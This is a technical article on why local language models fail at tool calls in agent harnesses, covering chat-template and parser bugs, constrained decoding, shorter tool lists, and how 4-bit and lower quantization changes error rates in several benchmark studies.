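Whether a model calls a tool depends heavily on the text around the request. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B on coding tasks. The average probability that the model would start a call was 85% with neutral wording and 0.4% with a verb such as "discuss". They then removed parts of the prompt in turn. The model made almost no calls without the lines that set out the call format, but when the prompt contained only those lines and the request, it made one nearly every time, whatever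 the verb. A template that omits those lines can therefore make a capable model look as if it can't use tools.

### When the software is at fault

In March 2026, llama.cpp's creator, Gerganov, warned that what people see a local model do in a coding agent is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". He blamed the long chain of components involved, which different parties develop (reposted in Willison, 2026).

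The clearest example involves Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It is far too large for a laptop, but its calls go through the same steps. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer ran the model on vLLM and sent it a standard set of 4,000 requests. It made only 218 valid calls, whereas on Moonshot's own service it had made 1,286 calls on the same test, all valid.

The developer found three bugs. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of making a tool call. The template wrote a scrap of code into the prompt when an earlier message was empty. The parser threw away usable calls because their identifiers differed slightly from the form it expected.

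After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, and some named tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not on the current list. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting what the model can write, so the service's perfect score had hidden this weakness in the model.

Gemma 4 had a similar problem on home machines, where users reported loops. A reply in *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a forum thread on Hugging Face, suggests that the likeliest cause is a mixture of two formats in the prompt. Harnesses often store a call's arguments as a JSON string. If the template pastes that string into Gemma 4's own syntax at the next step, the model may copy the mixture into its next call. The parser then rejects the call, and a retry adds another bad example to the context.

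The template did produce malformed text when it received arguments as a string. A fix on the model's Hugging Face page makes it stop with an error instead. The person who started the thread had seen the same malformed calls with 16-bit weights, which rules out quantization as the cause, and later wrote that a vLLM update had solved the problem.

A template bug can remain on a user's machine long after it is fixed, because a GGUF file contains its own copy of the template. Updating llama.cpp doesn't change that copy, so users have to download the model again or load a newer template separately. The runtime can also ignore a good template in the file. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user who downloaded Gemma 4 from Hugging Face through Ollama got a cut-down template with no section for tools.

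Developers don't always agree on what the template should do. The same fix for Gemma 4 keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt during a chain of tool calls, but an automated audit, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning*, recommends removing that reasoning. On an altered version of Gemma 4, the audit found endless repetition in 4 of 12 runs with the old reasoning in the prompt and in none without it. Twelve runs of one altered model are too few to settle this for the whole family.

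### Telling a bug from a weak model

Software bugs can easily be mistaken for four of the five failures. A faulty template leads the model to write malformed syntax, and a missing parser makes it seem that the model never made a call. Wrong arguments can come from a parser that expects the label "arguments" when the model writes "parameters". According to Red Hat, which helps develop vLLM, such a parser may pass on empty values without raising an error. If the software between the harness and the model mislabels a tool's result, the model may not recognise it and will then repeat the call, as if it had ignored the result.

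Hallucinated tool names are harder to explain by parser errors, because a parser would not normally make up a name. They are good evidence that the model is at fault, provided that the tool list reached the prompt.

A user can find the faulty part by testing the chain in order:

1. Send one request straight to the runtime, with one simple tool and no harness. Wilson gives a command for this that takes about a minute. If a well-formed call appears in the ordinary text of the reply, the model did its part and the parser is missing or wrong.
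2. If the call is absent or malformed, read the exact prompt that the runtime built. A missing tool list or stray code points to the template. llama.cpp writes "Chat format: Generic" in its log when it doesn't recognise a template. Its server may also need the `--jinja` option, which Liquid AI, a developer of small models, calls mandatory for tool calls with its own.
3. If the single call works, add a tool result, then a second call, then the harness. The fault probably lies in whichever addition first causes a failure.
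4. If the prompt is correct and the model's raw output still contains the wrong tool or value in repeated runs, the weights are at fault. Running the 16-bit version shows whether quantization is responsible.

Few people who report that a local model "can't do tool calls" have gone through these steps, which makes their reports hard to interpret.

### Three tests on home machines

Böckeler ran 4-bit Qwen and Gemma 4 models in LM Studio, with OpenCode and Pi as harnesses. The models often failed at tool calls but could usually recover. A typical mistake was to write `file.path` instead of `filePath`. The harness returned an error and the model tried again. She suspects that differences between harnesses make this worse. To replace text in a file, Pi takes the arguments `old_text` and `new_text`, OpenCode `oldString` and `newString`, and Claude Code, as far as she could tell, `old_string` and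 `new_string`.

One of her tasks was to add a chart of visitors' countries to a 450-line script. Working through a harness, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B reasoned at great length and edited the file so slowly that she gave up after 8 to 12 minutes. She pasted the whole script into a plain chat window with no tools and got a working version in about 6 minutes. The model could write the code, so the difficulty was probably in working through the agent loop.

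In her automated runs of the same task, Qwen failed in 5 of 7 runs on the 48-gigabyte laptop but only once on the 64-gigabyte one, with the same settings. She calls this difference a mystery, though with so few runs it could be chance. In the failed runs, the tool calls worked but the chart lacked its country labels. She also gave the agent a browser to look at its own work, but the agent never opened it, and a parser would not report that missing call.

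In the May 2026 post *auto-bench*, Schwartz calls a quantized Gemma 4 "completely unusable" in coding agents such as OpenCode because it repeated itself endlessly or got the call syntax wrong. He says most quantized open models he tries as agents don't work. He doesn't specify the Gemma 4 model size, file or runtime. The repetition and syntax errors match the template and parser bugs that other users reported, so his experience doesn't show that quantization caused the failures.

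Schwartz measured a different model, the very small Qwen3.5-2B. He used Auto-bench, a program that runs many versions of a model through the same coding task, to test 22 files of the model. The task was one easy problem from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs for agents to fix, and each file had eight attempts. The table shows some of the results.

| File | Solved, of 8 |
|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 0 |
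| Q8_0 | 4 |
| Q6_K | 7 |
| Q5_K_M | 8 |
| Q4_K_M | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 5 |
| The three 2-bit files | 0 each |

One task can't support Schwartz's conclusion that the original model was "broken" for this task and that quantization repaired it. The gap between none and eight out of eight is too wide to be luck, so the choice of file mattered here. But the scores rise and fall without any pattern above 3 bits, and a second 6-bit file, even closer to the original than Q6_K, solved the problem only three times. A likelier explanation is that this problem is at the limit of what such a small model can do, so any slight change to the weights can determine whether the model solves it. The files could rank quite differently on another problem. The 2-bit results are easier to believe, since two of those files timed out in five and six of their eight attempts.

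Docker's comparison covers more models but uses easier tasks. After the trouble with the shopping assistant, Docker's developers ran 3,570 tests across 21 local and hosted models on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. A typical request was to add an iPhone to the cart. Each test accepted several sensible sequences of calls and allowed up to five rounds. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of a model's calls that were valid with the share of necessary calls it made.

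A 4-bit Qwen3 14B scored 0.971, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 at 0.974, but took about 142 seconds per interaction. Docker saw no significant difference between quantized and unquantized versions. Two 8-billion-parameter models trained specially for tool calls came last, with 0.570 and 0.484, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored lower than a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Those low scores could reflect weak models or unsuitable templates, which the test doesn't distinguish. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison is still evidence that a small local model could already manage short tasks with a handful of tools.

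### Constrained decoding

Runtimes can prevent malformed calls instead of repairing them afterwards. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the runtime picks one. In constrained decoding, the runtime first sets the probability to zero for any token that could not continue a valid call under the tool's schema.

Suppose a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its `unit`, and the model has written `"unit": "`. For the next token, the model assigns a probability of 60% to one that begins "metric", 25% to one that begins "celsius", 5% to one that begins "fahrenheit" and 10% to everything else. The runtime rules out all but the two permitted beginnings and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, so "celsius" now has 25 ÷ 30, or 83%, and "fahrenheit" has 17%. Red Hat (2025) gives a similar example in which the model can answer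 only "red", "blue" or "green", so it can't reply with a sentence about its favourite colour.

With a complete schema, constrained decoding guarantees that the parser can read the call, that the tool is on the list, and that the required arguments are present and have the right types. It doesn't guarantee that the call is right. If the user asked about Kyoto and the model writes "Tokyo", the call is still valid, because the schema only requires text. vLLM's *Tool Calling* describes the guarantee as "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". Constrained decoding also doesn't ensure that the model uses the tool's result.

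Restricting a model to listed tool names can make an error harder to notice. A model that tries to call a nonexistent `open_file` normally gets an error message and another chance. If the runtime blocks that name, the model has to choose a listed one, and the harness will run the call even if it is the wrong tool.

Many agents run without this protection. vLLM always enforces the schema when a request requires a tool call, but then the model must call a tool even if the user only says hello. Agents normally use the "auto" setting, which lets the model choose between a call and an answer. In that mode, vLLM enforces the schema only if the harness has marked at least one tool as "strict". Otherwise the model writes freely and the parser extracts what it can.

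### Fewer tools and shorter instructions

Long instructions and tool descriptions use up context, which is scarce on a home machine, and a long list of tools gives the model more chances to choose badly. Böckeler therefore ran her harnesses without add-on tools and avoided Claude Code because it reportedly puts a lot of text in the context.

In *Less is More*, Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues (2024) tested shorter tool lists on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. They asked a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B to plot captions of satellite images of the UK from autumn 2009. Given all 46 tools from a mapping benchmark, the model chose the wrong one and took 30 seconds. With 19 tools, it chose the right one and took 20 seconds. The shorter list also fit into a context window half the size, which cut the time to 17 seconds.

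That was a single request, so they built a system to shorten the list of tools automatically. The model first receives the request without any tools and describes the tools it would need. A second, much smaller model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The system compares these with the numbers for the real tools and gives the model only the closest matches, or a group of tools that tasks often need together. If nothing matches well, or the call fails, the model gets the full list of tools.

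The researchers tested a shorter list of tools on 230 requests from each of two benchmarks. On the simpler benchmark, where most requests need one call, it cut the running time of most models by half or more. Most models also became more accurate, though one from Mistral did not. Llama 3.1 8B now chose the right tool 94% of the time but completed only 44% of the requests, because success also required using the tool properly. A shorter list makes the right tool easier to find, but the model still has to fill in the arguments. These models are at least two years old, and newer ones may cope with longer lists.

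Users can also reduce the number of calls a task needs. Böckeler considers whether she can tell the agent which files to change, because otherwise it has to search for them, which takes more calls and fills more of its context before it starts editing.

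## What quantization does to tool calls

People who download a 4-bit file usually expect it to work about as well as the original model. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. On single-turn tests, where a model answers one question and stops, 4-bit weights cost no more than a point or two.
2. An agent relies on the abilities that those tests measure, such as following instructions, reasoning and writing code.
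3. So 4-bit weights should make an agent only slightly worse.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, gives typical figures for the first step. Its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.5 over seven benchmarks at 16 bits and 89.6 at 8 bits. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, lowered that model's average by 1.1 points and that of a 375-billion-parameter model by 0.6.

For the larger model, that small loss came from rounding activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes from its input, to 4 bits. NVFP4 can round these as well as the weights. The developers compared three versions with the same 4-bit weights. The average over three benchmarks fell by 0.7 points with 4-bit activations and hardly at all with 8-bit or 16-bit ones.

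Agents can lose much more performance when activations are quantized to 4 bits. In *Mix-Quant* (2026), quantizing both weights and activations to 4 bits lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.7 to 76.3 on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. Q4_K_M and AWQ files store only the weights at low precision, so we can infer little about them from this result. The claim to test is that quantizing only the weights to 4 bits is nearly lossless.

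A quantized model's score on a single-turn test may not predict how well it works as an agent. The test marks one answer right or wrong, while an agent makes many calls, each of which has to name a tool exactly. The agent also sees the result of each call, so a quantized model can make more mistakes than the original and still finish the task by correcting them.

### The same score with twice the failure rate

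Jang, Yang and colleagues counted those mistakes on τ²-bench in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026). In this benchmark, the agent works for a company and a second model plays the customer. In the retail part, only the agent has tools, for example to look up an order. In the telecom part, the customer also has tools, such as an airplane mode switch or a phone speed test. The agent can't use these itself, so it has to ask the customer to use them.

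Each part has 114 tasks, and the researchers ran every task four times, for 456 conversations per model and precision. At the end of a conversation, a program checks whether the company's database is in the right state and whether the task's other conditions hold. After ten failed tool calls, the benchmark's error budget, the conversation ends and counts as a failure.

The agents ran at 16 bits, at 8 bits and at 4 bits with AWQ. The customer was always Qwen 3.6 27B at 16 bits, so only the agent's precision changed. The table shows the telecom results. An "unlisted call" (also called a tool-name hallucination) is a call to a tool that isn't on the agent's list.

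| Model | Score, 16-bit (%) | Score, 4-bit (%) | Unlisted calls, 16-bit (%) | Unlisted calls, 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After accounting for the number of comparisons, chance could explain all of the score changes. Repeating a run with the same model changed the score by about 1.5 points. The 4-bit weights did not measurably lower these agents' scores.

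Gemma 4 31B called an unlisted tool in 649 of 3,326 calls (19.5%) at 16 bits and in 1,646 of 4,302 (38.3%) at 4 bits. The 8-bit model was no worse than the original, at 17.0%, so the whole increase came between 8 bits and 4.

The 4-bit model made the same mistakes as the 16-bit original, but more often. Only 3 of its 1,646 calls to unlisted tools used a name that the 16-bit model had never tried, and the two models' frequencies for each name had a correlation of 0.97. Nearly all the names belonged to real tools on the customer's side. The model identified what needed checking on the phone but tried to check it directly.

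In one task, a customer abroad couldn't send picture messages. The 16-bit agent asked the customer to run `can_send_mms` on the phone, and together they solved the problem. The 4-bit agent tried to call `can_send_mms` itself four times in a row. It then worked out that the phone was on a slow network and got the customer to change the setting, as the 16-bit agent had. But then it tried to call `check_apn_settings`, another of the customer's tools, six times. All ten calls failed, and the agent did not complete the task.

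Those ten failures were two mistakes, repeated word for word. Because of such repetition, the rise in the error rate overstates the rise in separate mistakes. The 4-bit model used up its error budget in 46 conversations, compared with 5 for the original. The 41 additional conversations account for roughly 410 of the 997 extra unlisted calls.

Qwen 3.6 was almost unaffected. Qwen 3.5 27B got significantly worse, but its failure rate started so low that still only about one call in eighty failed this way. No model made an unlisted call in the retail part, where the customer has no tools for the agent to confuse with its own. The typical retail mistake was to look up a customer or order that didn't exist. These failed lookups rose from 4.2% to 5.7% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which could be chance, and changed by less than half a percentage point in the other three models.

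### How the error budget hides the damage

Gemma 4 31B made an average of 1.45 failed calls per conversation at 16 bits and 3.64 at 4 bits. Each conversation was allowed ten failed calls, so most could stay within the limit despite the increase. The 4-bit model was no worse at recovering from failures, which fits the finding in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) that neither 8-bit nor 4-bit models recover consistently better.

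Jang and colleagues then reviewed the recorded conversations and counted each one as a failure if it had more than a chosen number of failed tool calls.

| Failed calls allowed | 16-bit lead over 4-bit (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 16.7 |

For Gemma 4 31B in telecom, reducing the allowed failures from ten to two lowered the 16-bit model's score by 10 points and the 4-bit model's by 25. In the other model-and-domain combinations, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit models widened by at most 0.2 points. This is what we would expect if the error budget was hiding damage from quantization, because only Gemma 4 31B in telecom had many extra failures to hide.

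The researchers calculated the results for the stricter limits from records of earlier runs, and they say a new run would be the decisive test. I expect a new run to give the same results, because an agent that doesn't know the limit should make the same calls up to the cut-off. A bigger weakness is that the positive evidence comes from one model in one domain.

The study also tested a repair step, in which a program checked each call before it reached the tools. If the call was invalid, the program sent the model an error message and asked for a corrected call, up to three times. With repair, the 4-bit model's unlisted calls fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and its score rose from 65.4% to 71.3%, higher than the 16-bit model's score without repair.

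Unlisted calls fell partly because a rejected call never reaches the tools and the logs keep only the version that the program accepts. The 5.9-point rise in the score is better evidence. It was the only significant change among fifteen combinations of model and precision, so it could be luck, though it occurred in the combination with the most to repair. Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 4.2 points lower with repair at 4 bits, which may also be chance. Constrained decoding would block unlisted names, but the researchers didn't test it.

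### Why rounding might repeat old mistakes

Jang and colleagues explain the pattern through the scores, called logits, that a model gives to each possible next token. The token with the highest logit wins, since the agents in this experiment always took the likeliest token. The margin is the logit of the right token minus that of its strongest rival:

margin = logit of the right token − logit of the best wrong token

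A margin of 3 makes the right token about 20 times as likely as its rival, while a margin of 0.25 makes it only 1.3 times as likely. A negative margin means the model gets this choice wrong. Rounding the weights shifts every logit a little, which adds noise to the margin. This noise may change the sign of a small margin but not a large one.

Suppose the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a normal distribution, the chances are as follows.

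| Margin at 16 bits | Choice at 16 bits | Chance of a wrong choice at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | about one in a billion |
| 1 | right | 2% |
| 0.25 | right | 31% |
| −0.25 | wrong | 69% |
| −3 | wrong | almost 100% |

Now take three made-up models that each face 1,000 choices:

- **Mostly confident.** 990 choices have a margin of 3 and 10 have a margin of 0.25. The model makes no mistakes at 16 bits and about 3 at 4 bits.
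- **Often only just right.** 600 choices have a margin of 3, 300 have 0.25 and 100 have −0.25. Mistakes rise from 100 to about 162, because 93 of the narrowly right choices go wrong and only 31 of the wrong ones come right.
- **Evenly balanced.** 600 choices have a margin of 3, 200 have 0.25 and 200 have −0.25. The model makes about 200 mistakes at either precision, because the changes cancel out.

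This explains why the 4-bit model used the same wrong names as before. When quantization flips a close choice between tokens, the model picks the token that was in second place, which is often a mistake it occasionally made at 16 bits. This also explains why quantization had so little effect on Qwen 3.6, which almost never named an unlisted tool. The balanced case could describe Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which started with the same error rate as the 31B model but made only about 5% more calls to unlisted tools after quantization.

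The size of the effect is harder to explain. Noise that is equally likely to help or hurt can overturn at most half of the narrowly right choices. For the error rate to rise by 18.8 points in this way, at least 38% of all Gemma's calls would have to have been narrowly right at 16 bits, which seems a lot. Repeated calls probably account for some of the rise. The rounding may also have pushed many similar choices in the same direction, since the weights change once and the model then handles similar situations repeatedly. The logs don't contain logits, so nobody has measured how narrow the choices were.

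A low error rate at 16 bits is therefore a reasonable sign that a model will stay accurate at 4 bits, at least for that kind of error. A high rate is a warning, but it doesn't predict how much worse the model will get.

### How much of this applies to a laptop

Jang and colleagues ran their agents in vLLM on NVIDIA A100 server cards, with AWQ weights and a 16-bit KV cache. A laptop user is more likely to run a Q4_K_M GGUF file in llama.cpp, perhaps with an 8-bit cache. AWQ and Q4_K_M round weights differently, so the same model could make more or fewer errors on the laptop.

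The two model families also had different AWQ settings, with one scale for every 32 weights in Gemma and every 128 in Qwen. Smaller groups are normally more accurate, so this doesn't explain why Gemma did worse, but using the same settings would make the comparison between families cleaner.

The telecom task is also unusual because the customer has a second set of tools. Most of Gemma's errors came from confusing those tools with its own, and a coding agent on a laptop has no such customer. The retail results, which show no clear damage, may be a better guide to such an agent. It could still make similar errors if its harness mentions tools that aren't currently available, as when Kimi K2 called old tools on vLLM.

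### Coding agents and other tests at 4 bits

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as coding agents on 115 programming-contest problems, three times each. The agents had one tool, which ran Python code, and could use it up to five times per problem. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The paper tested them at 16 bits and at 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ.

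No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but the problems were very hard for these models. The best score was 13.9% (48 solutions in 345 attempts), by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen at 16 bits. With AWQ, its score fell to 10.7% (37 solutions). This loss of almost a quarter of the solutions just missed significance, so the test can't show that 4-bit weights are harmless for this model.

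The way the models worked changed more clearly:

- The 7-billion-parameter Qwen solved 17 problems without running any code at 16 bits, and 10 with the tool. With AWQ it solved none without the tool and 25 with it.
- Devstral tried to use the tool on 42% of problems at 16 bits, 27% with AWQ and 21% with GPTQ. Most of its calls had the wrong format at every precision.

Qwen may have started testing programs that were already correct, so the change isn't necessarily a loss. But its total fell only from 27 to 25, so someone who looked only at the score would have missed that it now depended entirely on the tool. Devstral changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that quantization has no single effect on how readily a model calls tools.

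An earlier and broader test, ACBench, seems at first to show clearer harm. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4-bit weights reduce performance by 1% to 3% in tool use and multi-step planning, but by 10% to 15% in "real-world" applications. If these figures were right, tests of single calls would seriously understate the harm to complete tasks.

The detailed results are more mixed. The table shows the average percentage of each task's intermediate goals that Qwen2.5-7B met in the five real-world environments. I calculated the averages in the last row.

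| Environment | 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho (text adventures) | 8.2 | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 33.6 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| Tool-Query (looking things up) | 44.0 | 47.2 | 42.3 |
| Tool-Operation (making changes) | 20.0 | 21.5 | 15.7 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 26.8 | 17.3 | 26.4 |
| Average | 26.5 | 26.6 | 24.0 |

AWQ more than doubled the score in one environment and cut it by a third in another, but left the average unchanged. GPTQ lowered the average by about a tenth. InternLM2.5, the other standard 7-billion-parameter model in this test, averaged 17.0 at 16 bits, 16.1 with AWQ and 17.8 with GPTQ. Each environment had only 20 to 90 tasks, so I'd expect large swings and wouldn't rely on the figure of 10% to 15%.

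The tool-use scores support the smaller figure for most models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0 at 16 bits, 70.1 with AWQ and 71.0 with GPTQ. Mistral-7B has identical scores on every subtest for 8-bit, AWQ and GPTQ. Three different rounding methods are unlikely to produce identical scores, so that part of the table probably contains a mistake.

One subtest is a better warning for tool users. AWQ lowered InternLM2.5's score for writing a plan in JSON, the format of most tool calls, from 73.7 to 45.3, though its plain-text score rose slightly, from 44.3 to 48.5. GPTQ did not lower the score in either format. A particular 4-bit file can therefore be bad at structured output even if the same model works well when quantized to 4 bits with another method.

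### From 8 bits down to 2

Prejzner used GGUF files on an RTX 4090 to test three models that can handle Polish on 67 tasks with five weather tools. The requests were mostly in Polish and the tool descriptions in English. The models were Bielik-11B, Bielik-Minitron-7B and Llama-PLLuM-8B, which comes from a different family. The developers of Bielik-Minitron-7B made it by removing parts of Bielik-11B and training the rest to imitate the original model.

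The table shows how many of the 67 tasks each model completed.

| File type | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B | Llama-PLLuM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Q6_K | 56 | 31 | 12 |
| Q5_K_M | 50 | 35 | 7 |
| Q4_K_M | 36 | 34 | 15 |
| Q3_K_M | 48 | 31 | 15 |
| Q2_K | 3 | 10 | 1 |

All three models, one a fairly good agent, one mediocre and one poor, collapsed between 3 bits and 2, and each drop was far too large to be chance. Schwartz's 2-bit files of a small Qwen model also solved no tasks. Prejzner concludes that nobody should run these models as agents below 3 bits. That conclusion does not cover models trained for very low precision.

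Above 2 bits, the results don't improve steadily with more bits. Bielik-11B completed 54 tasks at 8 bits but only 36 at 4 bits (Q4_K_M), which isn't "nearly lossless". The 8-bit file completed 19 tasks that the 4-bit file failed, and failed one that the 4-bit file completed. But the 3-bit file completed 48, so a shortage of bits can't fully explain the drop. After Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons, the 4-bit file was no longer significantly worse than the 3-bit or 5-bit one. He has no explanation for the dip.

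Chance can also affect results more than precision does. Prejzner's main runs always took the most likely token. When he sampled Bielik-11B's tokens more randomly, as many users do, three runs of the same 8-bit file completed 8, 49 and 48 tasks. Most failures in the run that completed 8 involved badly formatted output. Someone who tried each file only once could easily blame quantization for that result.

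### Different ways to fail

The models all collapsed, but they failed in different ways. In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, Bielik-11B wrote a well-formed final answer at the first step without calling a tool, usually with an invented temperature or forecast. Eighteen of those answers followed an example sentence in its instructions, which said that it was 7.5°C and raining in Kraków.

Bielik-Minitron-7B's typical failed attempt at 2 bits lasted four steps and used about 9,100 tokens, compared with one step and 1,500 tokens for the larger model. At 3 bits, the 7B model often ran out of steps. Llama-PLLuM-8B mostly wrote calls in a readable format at every precision but chose the wrong calls or values.

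Bielik-Minitron-7B also had a fault at 8 bits that was unrelated to low precision. Each call was supposed to have `call_tool` in one field and the tool's name in another. The model did this correctly for the first two tools in a task, then often put the third tool's name in the wrong field. A simple repair step raised its total from 30 to 38 tasks at 8 bits, a larger gain than from any change of precision above 2 bits. The same step didn't help Bielik-11B, which didn't make that mistake.

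These differences affect which automatic checks would catch a failure. A step limit would stop a model that keeps going, but neither a step limit nor a check for valid JSON would catch one that invents an answer immediately.

### The scoring error that moved the cliff

In Prejzner's first full run, a scoring flaw made the collapse seem to start between 4 bits and 3. Some tasks asked for an average, and the correct answer had awkward decimals, such as 7.76. If the two values were 7.50 and 8.02, a model that rounded the second to 8.0 would get 7.75. That is a reasonable answer, but the scoring program looked for "7.76" and would mark it wrong.

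This affected 14 of 96 arithmetic failures. Prejzner reran the tasks after changing them so that intermediate rounding no longer altered the answer. The drop between 4 bits and 3 was no longer significant, and performance instead collapsed one step lower.

He found two more such problems. In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, the program expected the answer as text, `"46.4"`, and rejected the number `46.4`. The 8-bit Bielik-11B passed 2 of 10 tasks that needed four tool calls under that rule, and 9 without it. In some other tasks, any model that used a tool failed, although the instructions didn't forbid using one.

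A comparison between precisions is fair only if such rules affect every file equally. They may not, because a slight change in the weights can change how a model rounds or formats its answers. Few home users who compare files check for this.

Prejzner's results have other limits. He ran no 16-bit versions, so his baseline was already quantized. The three models are small and specialised. The model files came from different sources, and he made the two lowest-precision versions of Bielik-Minitron-7B himself from the 8-bit file.

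### Invented package names

A tool call can have the right tool and format but still contain an invented value. Shell commands are a common case. For example, a coding agent may write a command to install a software package that doesn't exist, and the harness won't catch the error because the call itself is valid.

Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, asked Qwen coding models of five sizes for commands to install packages for the Go programming language. They counted a package as invented if its web address didn't respond. The table shows the share of invented packages for four of the models on tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

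| Parameters | Full precision (%) | 8-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.6 | 43.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 46.2 | 44.2 | 62.9 |
| 7 billion | 34.0 | 34.1 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 30.5 | 29.2 | 37.1 |

The 8-bit models were about as good as the originals. At 4 bits, the smallest model invented almost every package it named, while the largest got only moderately worse. Package names are hard to recall because the model has to reproduce an exact address, and one wrong token makes the address useless. Small models can probably tolerate less error in what they have memorized.

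The 7-billion-parameter model is an exception. Its invention rate fell to 10.2% at 4 bits, but it also named far fewer packages, 1,655 instead of 4,185. It did not improve in this way on the other two sets of tasks. Haque and colleagues' conclusion that quantization "consistently" increases invention is therefore too strong.

The absolute rates may also be too high because, as the researchers acknowledge, Go can sometimes download a package whose address doesn't respond in a browser. This error should affect all precisions about equally, so it can't explain a jump from 41% to 96%. The researchers also used a simple rounding method that, unlike AWQ and GPTQ, doesn't use sample text. A better method might have done less harm.

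If a model invents a package name, the install command usually fails and the agent can try again. But attackers can look for names that models often invent and publish malicious packages under them. The command then installs the attacker's code without an error, and the benchmark score might even go up.

### When extra failed calls matter

Quantization may not have damaged Gemma 4 31B at all. The model completed almost as many telecom tasks at 4 bits as at 16, and people use agents to complete tasks. A call to a tool that doesn't exist changes nothing, since the harness just returns an error. The extra failures made conversations slightly longer, from 16.4 turns to 17.9. Most people would accept that for a model that needs less than a third of the memory.

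I still think "damaged" is the right word, because the 4-bit model is worse at choosing a tool and gets the same result only when something else makes up for it. Whether the user should care depends on what happens after a failed call.

Mistakes do little harm when a programmer is watching a coding agent, because the agent sees the error and tries again, tests catch some of the bad code, and version control can undo the rest. The share of finished tasks is a good measure for this use. The evidence gives little reason to avoid a 4-bit version of a model that handles tools well, but more reason to avoid a 2-bit version.

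The number of failed calls matters more if the harness stops after two or three errors, or if the agent runs overnight with nobody to interrupt it when it repeats the same call. It also matters when a customer is waiting, because every failure adds a delay.

For agents that send messages, delete files or spend money, neither number is enough. An unlisted call does no harm, but a valid call with the wrong recipient or amount does, and the user may not be able to reverse it. Jang and colleagues' stricter error budget counts all failed calls equally and can't count wrong calls that succeed. Someone planning to use a 4-bit model for such work should compare the arguments of its calls with those of an 8-bit version on the same tasks.

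## Whether errors add up over a long task

A 4-bit model can make more mistakes per call than the original model and still finish as many tasks, at least when the tasks are short. Many users expect it to finish fewer long tasks than the original, because each extra step adds another chance to fail.

### The compounding argument

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task. The agent then finishes with probability

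pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of its 50-step tasks, because 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 78%. A small test of single calls could easily miss this 1.5-point difference in per-step accuracy.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its failed steps, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of all steps do lasting harm, and the probability of finishing becomes

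(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent repairs half its errors, a 2% failure rate per step effectively becomes 1%. Its chance of completing a 50-step task then rises from 36% to 61%.

| Success per step | Errors repaired | 10 steps | 50 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | none | 82% | 36% | 5% |
| 98% | half | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 99.5% | none | 95% | 78% | 47% |
| 99.5% | half | 98% | 88% | 69% |

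The last column is realistic. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports an average of about 150 tool calls per task in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark.

### Where the formula breaks down

In practice, errors often lead to more errors, but the formula treats steps as independent. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and mistakes already in the context made new ones more likely, whatever the model's size. Letting the models reason before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes.

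This effect is called self-conditioning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual review of failed runs on more realistic tasks. Something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These are rough estimates, because people could often disagree about which step was wrong.

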